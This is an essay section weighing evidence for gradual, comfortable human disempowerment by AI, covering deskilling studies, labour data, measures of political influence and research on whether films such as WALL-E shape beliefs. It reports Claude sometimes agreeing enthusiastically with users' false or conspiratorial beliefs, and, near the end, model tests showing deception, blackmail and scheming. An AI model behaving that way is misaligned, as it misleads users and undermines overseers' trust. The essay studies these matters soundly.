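Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from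 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

AI may not have caused this alarming fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could also explain it, though the fall remained after a statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study included 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without its help.

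The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which the researchers hadn't expected, according to The Hospitalist. But chance alone would produce some of this difference, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

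A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

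| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterward than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, about the split expected by chance.

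The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill among the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That does seem to rule out a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although that estimate has a wide interval and the two studies counted different things. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for that group is weaker.

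Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That possibility matters a lot for arguments about enfeeblement, because losing a skill that comes back after a few months of practice is very different from the lasting weakness in the passengers' legs.

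### Learners who never got the skill

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had a skill to lose, beginners who use AI may never acquire one. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI and human skill, calls this "never-skilling" to distinguish it from deskilling. Over a generation, never-skilling could matter more, because today's experts will eventually retire.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the work. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group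 wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. It fell furthest behind on finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer needs most.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the high scorers may just have asked better questions.

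Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies provide some evidence about reliance on AI. In the first, 35% of the people they told not to use AI used it anyway. They gave stricter warnings in the next one, and 25% still did. People doing paid tasks online have an obvious motive to take short cuts, but employees do too.

School experiments have had mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with it did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that another version of the GPT-4 tutor, which gave structured help, largely avoided this harm.

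*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 for the first 12 and lost it without warning for the last three. They did worse on those three than people who had worked alone throughout, and they gave up more readily. It is hard to know how much of this drop reflects lost ability. *When AI performs, what remains?* suggests that motivation may explain part of such a drop, and most people would probably be a little less motivated if someone took away their calculator halfway through a test.

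Other experiments found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Access to AI may have made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which would inflate that score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, with 211 participants. Students who had asked for explanations made most of the gains, while the gains of those who had asked the AI to write text for them disappeared once they no longer had access to it.

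*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found that some of the benefit survived, with no sign of harm. However, its follow-up questions came immediately after the task and were about the same task. Customer-support agents in another study kept part of their improvement when their AI system went down, which is better evidence because it comes from an ordinary workplace.

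Asking AI for explanations seems to help people learn, while asking it for answers seems to stop them. If so, whether AI enfeebles people depends on how they choose to use it. The evidence from outside experiments is less encouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analysed millions of records from a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and found that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The study is observational, so it can't rule out every other change in how students learned during those years.

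Most of the experiments on learners followed people for no more than a few weeks. The colonoscopy studies ran longer, six months in Poland and about three and a half years in Norway, but all of this evidence concerns particular tasks. People who are slightly worse at fractions or at finding polyps are still far more capable than the passengers on the *Axiom* in *WALL-E*. Even a helpless population can keep its power, as the southern islanders do with their yearly vote.

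### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, comes closer to measuring disempowerment. Two of the colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, making value judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values.

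Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these cases, the user typically proposed a belief, such as that they were the target of a conspiracy, and Claude enthusiastically agreed. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

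Signs of actual harm were even rarer. A user seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote and regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

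The measurements are rough. Claude itself rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether newer models were partly responsible, people had grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people had started giving ratings.

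Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average only when people had acted on Claude's advice and shown signs of regret. This is the best evidence so far that disempowerment can be comfortable, because it suggests that people can enjoy handing over their judgement without noticing what they lose.

The paper, though, counts a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their own values, so it isn't evidence of lost influence over society. By that definition, a deluded president is disempowered despite holding office. The *Axiom*'s captain would largely count as empowered at the end of the film, even if the ship had no switch to turn off the autopilot. Everyone in a country could have excellent conversations with Claude and still have no influence through their votes.

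### Jobs, income and who decides

Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose influence as institutions stop needing their work. The part about work concerns labour markets, and governments already collect good data on those.

The most discussed finding comes from an August 2025 analysis by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The analysis allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but other explanations remain possible. For example, technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations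 in Denmark and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in the first two years.

Even if AI caused the whole American decline, a 23-year-old who can't get a job as a programmer can still vote and may well find other work. Her difficulty matters to the argument as an early sign that employers need fewer people, but most workers would have to face the same difficulty before governments could do without them.

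Labour's share of national income is a more direct measure of that, but it is hard to interpret. In the United States it fell in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed cheap imports, the growth of a few dominant companies, older kinds of automation and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed. Another fall would need careful analysis before anyone attributed it to AI.

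A falling labour share is also compatible with rising wages. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 80. They would be better off but have less leverage. Both early relative disempowerment and a harmless boom would look like this, so the labour share can't be used to distinguish them.

For delegated decisions, people usually quote the number of firms that use AI. This is a poor measure of delegation, because a firm that uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as one that lets it refuse loans. It would be better to count the decisions that take effect without a person's approval, and how often someone who objects gets one reversed.

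Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why the reversals matter. From 2015 the government used an automated process, based on crude averaging rather than AI, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who often owed nothing. After people complained, sued and campaigned, the government abandoned the method in 2019 and later repaid the money. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Officials had delegated a great deal of power to a bad formula, but the public could still take that power back, though it took about four years.

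### How would anyone measure influence?

Political scientists have tried to measure directly how much influence citizens have on government. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans at different incomes wanted on 1,779 policy questions with what the government then did. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence after accounting for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, which leaves few cases that could show whose wishes counted.

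The method is imperfect, but researchers could repeat it every few years in many countries, and a trend would be informative even if people disputed the level. The 2014 result is also a reason not to attribute every sign of powerlessness to AI, since all of its data came from before 2003.

The table lists some measurements that would bear on comfortable disempowerment. Each has a rival explanation, and no single row would be enough.

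| What to measure | Would support the claim | Would weaken it | What else could cause a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living standards of people without paid work | They hold up or improve | They collapse, as in the harsher version | Economic growth, welfare reform |
| Share of tax revenue that depends on people working | It falls steeply | It stays roughly where it is | Ageing, changes in tax law |
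| How closely policy follows public opinion | It falls most where work has lost most value | It holds up there too | Polarisation, lobbying |
| Successful challenges to automated decisions | They dwindle as automated decisions multiply | They keep pace | Better decisions leave fewer to overturn |
| How well hospitals, banks and ministries run in rehearsals without AI | They get worse until nobody rehearses | They run adequately | Tight budgets, staff shortages |
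| Unaided skill after years of using AI | It falls and practice doesn't restore it | It holds up or soon returns | Changes in schooling or in who does the job |

The evidence in the third row matters most because it would test the link that Kulveit and colleagues rely on and their critics doubt. Suppose that by the early 2030s AI does half of the paid work in some countries and a tenth in others. If governments in the first group have become less responsive to voters and those in the second haven't, the structural argument will look much stronger. If governments in both groups are still about as responsive as each other, supporters of the argument will have to explain why losing economic leverage made no difference. They could say that politics lags behind the economy, but they ought to say now how long a lag they expect.

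The last two rows are about whether people could recover what they had lost. A bank that could run for a week without its AI systems in 2026 but can't in 2030 has lost an ability, though its customers wouldn't notice. Regulators could require rehearsals of running without AI and publish the results, as they already do with stress tests of banks' finances.

A few years without signs of disempowerment would be weaker evidence against the risk than sceptics might hope. If AI replaces few workers in that time, people will keep their bargaining power, so nobody will learn whether they could have kept their influence without that power.

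## Do films change beliefs about AI, and does citing them help?

A film can be worthless as evidence and still change what people believe. Yudkowsky thinks this happens all the time, but he cited no experiments. Psychologists have run many experiments on fiction and belief, mostly with short written stories unrelated to AI.

### Picking up facts from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false. The readers then took a general knowledge test and were more likely to give a wrong answer if they had just read it in a story.

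Knowing the right answer beforehand didn't protect readers much from errors in stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), participants repeated these errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly, even those they had answered most confidently. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained mistakes, but the students relied on the stories just as much. Making the stories easier to read, to free up attention for spotting errors, didn't help either.

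This is discouraging for a writer who hopes that adding "it's only a film" makes *WALL-E* safe to cite, but the experiments tested small facts mentioned in passing. A viewer of *WALL-E* might come away thinking that a seedling can sprout in an abandoned fridge, as one does in the film. Viewers are much less likely to absorb the claim that humanity is heading for a life in hover chairs without noticing, because that is more or less the film's subject and nobody has a correct answer in memory for it to displace.

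### Getting lost in a story

The better-known research on a story's main message is about absorption, which psychologists call transportation. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, measured it with a questionnaire. According to OnFiction (2014), eleven items were general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four were about images from the particular story. The story they used most was about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl, Katie, in a shopping mall.

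In four experiments by Green and Brock, with 69 to 274 participants each, readers who were more absorbed in a story held more beliefs that fitted it, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

Some of the causation could run the other way, since a person who already fears psychiatric patients may find a story about a murderous one more gripping. Green and Brock partly addressed this in their last experiment by giving some readers instructions designed to keep them from getting absorbed. Those readers ended up with fewer beliefs that matched the story.

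### Does the effect grow?

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes an experiment in which 58 people in Cologne read a 19-page story about a kidnapping and another 23 read an unrelated story. The characters in the kidnapping story make 16 remarks about the real world, half of them true and half false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Some participants rated their beliefs on a nine-point scale straight away, and the rest two weeks later. The table shows how far agreement with the truth moved among readers of the kidnapping story, compared with those who read the unrelated one.

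| What the story contained | Straight after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| True remarks | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| False remarks | −0.34 | −0.61 |

A story's influence on beliefs can grow after people finish it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter attribute this to readers forgetting where they got an idea before they forget the idea. Soon after finishing a story, people can usually tell which facts came from it, but Marsh and colleagues had found that they are worse at this a week later. On Appel and Richter's account, readers then stop discounting the idea for having come from a story.

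If this happens with films, someone who laughed at *WALL-E* in 2008 might take its premise more seriously today, having forgotten why it seems familiar. But the result is fragile. Appel and Richter tested the gap between the two rows, which widened from 0.34 to 0.76. About a third of that widening comes from the true remarks. The change in the second row alone is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

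Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, described the sleeper effect as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". They did get it reliably when people took in a message's arguments before learning that it was untrustworthy. People who watch *WALL-E* know beforehand that it's fiction, so this result gives little reason to expect a sleeper effect from the film.

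The best summary of the long-term evidence is Oschatz and Marker's (2020) meta-analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. It pooled 14 experiments that compared a story with a message such as a brochure, and tested people both immediately and up to six months later. Stories were slightly more persuasive, by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, with no real sign that the difference grew. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had received the story would be the more persuaded about 54% of the time.

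The advantage was in people's attitudes and intentions. For beliefs, it was 0.02 at first, which is practically nothing, and 0.11 later, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.34. This doesn't contradict Marsh or Appel, who compared people who had read a claim in a story with people who hadn't read it at all. A story can change beliefs without changing them more than a leaflet would. The comparison with a leaflet is the relevant one for a writer deciding whether to cite a film or set out an argument.

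Twelve of the 14 experiments were about health, and only seven clearly used fiction. The results may not carry over even from one audience to another. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (2021) tested the same messages on a national sample of American adults, a sample of state legislators and a group recruited online. It found that stories' effects on how absorbed people became and how much they wanted to argue back varied in direction as well as size.

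### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction has this effect, in one of the few experiments on science fiction and opinions about AI. They published the experiment in 2018 and describe it on the politics site Good Authority.

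Researchers asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have robots in mind when asked about the weapons. Some of the questions used the term "killer robots" for the weapons. Neither the question order nor the term had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Respondents who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first.

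The link with watching a lot of science fiction doesn't show that the films caused anything, because people who distrust machines may like films that match their views. The effect of question order is better evidence, since the order was random, but it comes from a small group of enthusiasts. Ticking films on a list is also very mild exposure to them. The study shows that a quick reminder of *The Terminator* doesn't make most people more hostile to autonomous weapons, but it can't measure the effect of decades of *Terminator* films, because both halves of the sample had lived with them.

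Arguments about military need can change people's opinions of these weapons, even though the frightening name didn't. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reports in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that the name made no difference to public opinion, though she thought it affected how the media covered the campaign.

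Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, has a different impression. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, he says he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate", and wonders whether people would fear such weapons without them. He and Carpenter could both be right if the films mostly affect what specialists and journalists talk about, rather than how many people want a ban.

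### What people in Britain expect

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight common ideas of what AI might do (*Scary Robots*, 2019). Three of them matter most here. "Ease" was the idea that AI could make daily life easier by letting people ask computers to do more tasks. "Obsolescence" was the idea that people might become "over reliant on machines", which would replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. "Uprising" was the idea that AI might let computers become more powerful than us.

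| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Comfortable disempowerment is roughly what people would get if Ease came true so completely that it also caused the other two. More people in the survey had heard of over-reliance than of powerful computers, and slightly more were concerned about it, which suggests that a writer doesn't need a film to introduce the worrying part.

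The survey's wording makes it hard to say more than that. The Obsolescence item mixes enfeeblement with unemployment and loneliness, and Cave and colleagues admit that it unintentionally overlapped with another of their eight ideas. Despite its name, the Uprising item doesn't mention a revolt, so a respondent thinking of Colossus and one thinking of a slow loss of influence would have given the same answer.

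Only 14 survey respondents mentioned fiction. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, and one each *I, Robot* and *Star Wars*. Nobody named *WALL-E*. These counts are weak evidence about films' influence, because the survey didn't ask where people got their ideas, and a film can affect someone who doesn't mention it. A quarter of those who explained what AI was talked about robots, which may be partly due to films.

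Nearly 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" This measures how powerless people felt, and most of them would probably have said they couldn't influence other things either, such as the price of petrol.

The public mood hasn't improved since. Desmarais (2026), in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* for Euronews, reports on a 2026 King's College London survey of over 4,500 people. Most respondents worried that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and the public was watching AI's growth "with more fear than excitement". The jobs question is about losing an income, so someone without that worry could still end up comfortable and disempowered, like the humans in *WALL-E*.

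### Nobody showed them WALL-E

None of these experiments showed people *WALL-E* or any other story of comfortable decline. The Cologne participants read about a kidnapping, Green and Brock's read about a murder, and Young and Carpenter's respondents received a list of films.

Experiments on warnings about AI have used material other than films. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. But headlines have no plot or characters, and these weren't about people living in comfort.

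The closest parallel may be *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which speeds up a slow process by having global warming bring on an ice age within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they saw it. Afterwards, people were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events, and they had trouble separating the science from the drama.

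If *WALL-E* works the same way, it could make people more uneasy about depending on machines while persuading them that losing control to machines is only fiction. Both sides of the dispute over citing films would then be partly right. A survey that measured only concern would miss the change in belief.

### Should writers cite the films?

The main argument for citing a film is that it conveys the idea quickly. Gradual disempowerment involves labour markets, tax revenue and bargaining power that people don't realise they have, and no single scene captures it. "Like the people in *WALL-E*" gives a general reader a picture to keep in mind while the writer explains the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues used the film more or less this way, for readers outside their usual field.

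Supporters of this use shouldn't rely too heavily on the research about stories, because it studied people who had just read or watched one, some of whom were too absorbed to argue back. Someone who comes across the title *WALL-E* in an argument may remember seeing the film years ago, but she isn't absorbed in it. A citation is more like Young and Carpenter's reminder, which had no effect on most people, than Green and Brock's murder story. A writer with a good argument should also want readers to question it.

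Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the case against in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He has the impression that when worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable and that it left the issue polarised and policy gridlocked.

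Yet Amodei opens the same essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. He calls his section on AI systems that act against people's wishes "I'm sorry, Dave", after the line with which HAL refuses an order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because he objects to people who used the language of science fiction where they needed evidence. He takes a question from *Contact* and a joke from *2001*, and doesn't base a prediction on either.

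He offers no evidence that the language caused the backlash, and there are other possible causes. Governments wanted growth and feared falling behind China, and the companies had a lot of money at stake. They might have lost interest in AI risk even if everyone had written about it in dry language. But others share his worry. Critch and Krueger thought that the association with science fiction had put some academics off the subject, and the speaker who called his machines "berserkers" saw this happen in a lecture room.

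The other drawback of citing a film is that readers may respond to its details instead of the writer's point. A writer who mentions *WALL-E* to talk about dependence may get a reply about obesity. The problem is worse with an audience that knows the film well, even though that audience also grasps the reference fastest.

On balance the evidence favours citing a film late and briefly, if at all, but it is so thin that one good experiment could change the answer. Researchers could give people one of three versions of the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues: one with the clause about *WALL-E*, one with Stuart Russell's cruise ship in its place, and one with neither. Two weeks later they could ask how likely the outcome seemed, whether a serious person could believe in it, and what the people living in that outcome had lost. The last question matters most, because if readers of the *WALL-E*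 version mostly answered "their fitness", the film would have made the argument harder to understand.

Researchers would need about 800 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size found in the meta-analysis. Appel and Richter's study had 81 participants in total.

### "It sounds like a film"

People often reject a claim about AI because it reminds them of a film. The resemblance counts against the claim only if false claims about the future resemble films more often than true ones do. False claims probably do resemble films slightly more often. Bostrom suggested that people find some futures plausible because they make good stories. If he is right, some film-like claims circulate only for that reason.

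But a claim's resemblance to a film justifies only a modest drop in confidence. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4), then notices that it sounds like a film. If she thinks false claims are one and a half times as likely as true ones to sound that way, her odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%. To get from 20% to 1% on resemblance alone, she would have to think false claims were about 25 times as likely to sound like films, which is hard to justify.

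If she has already examined the reasons for the claim, even the modest discount may be too much, because the resemblance was only a clue to whether those reasons were good.

H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, though his bombs kept exploding for weeks, unlike real ones. An adviser who told his government in 1939 to ignore atomic weapons because they came from a Wells novel would have made a disastrous mistake, even though Wells had written about them. The novel wasn't good evidence for the bomb either, since Wells also wrote about Martians and an invisible man. The evidence that such a bomb could work came from physics.

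Amodei similarly grants that some of the behaviour he fears in AI may sound far-fetched, but says that behaviour like it has already appeared in tests of Anthropic's models. He says researchers have seen deception, blackmail and scheming, among other behaviours. What these would lead to in a more powerful system is open to dispute, but "that only happens in films" is no longer a valid reply to the claim that an AI system might deceive someone.

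He also suggests that the films could help to bring about what they depict. AI models learn from text that includes many stories in which machines rebel, and he worries that these stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behavior. This would be a reason to take some claims that resemble film plots more seriously, but it has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any machine to rebel.

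Gradual disempowerment is hard to dismiss as something out of a film, because it can happen through ordinary business decisions, such as a freight company automating because its rival charges 8% less. Only the image of people living in chairs, as in *WALL-E*, sounds like a film, and Kulveit and colleagues never said that would happen.
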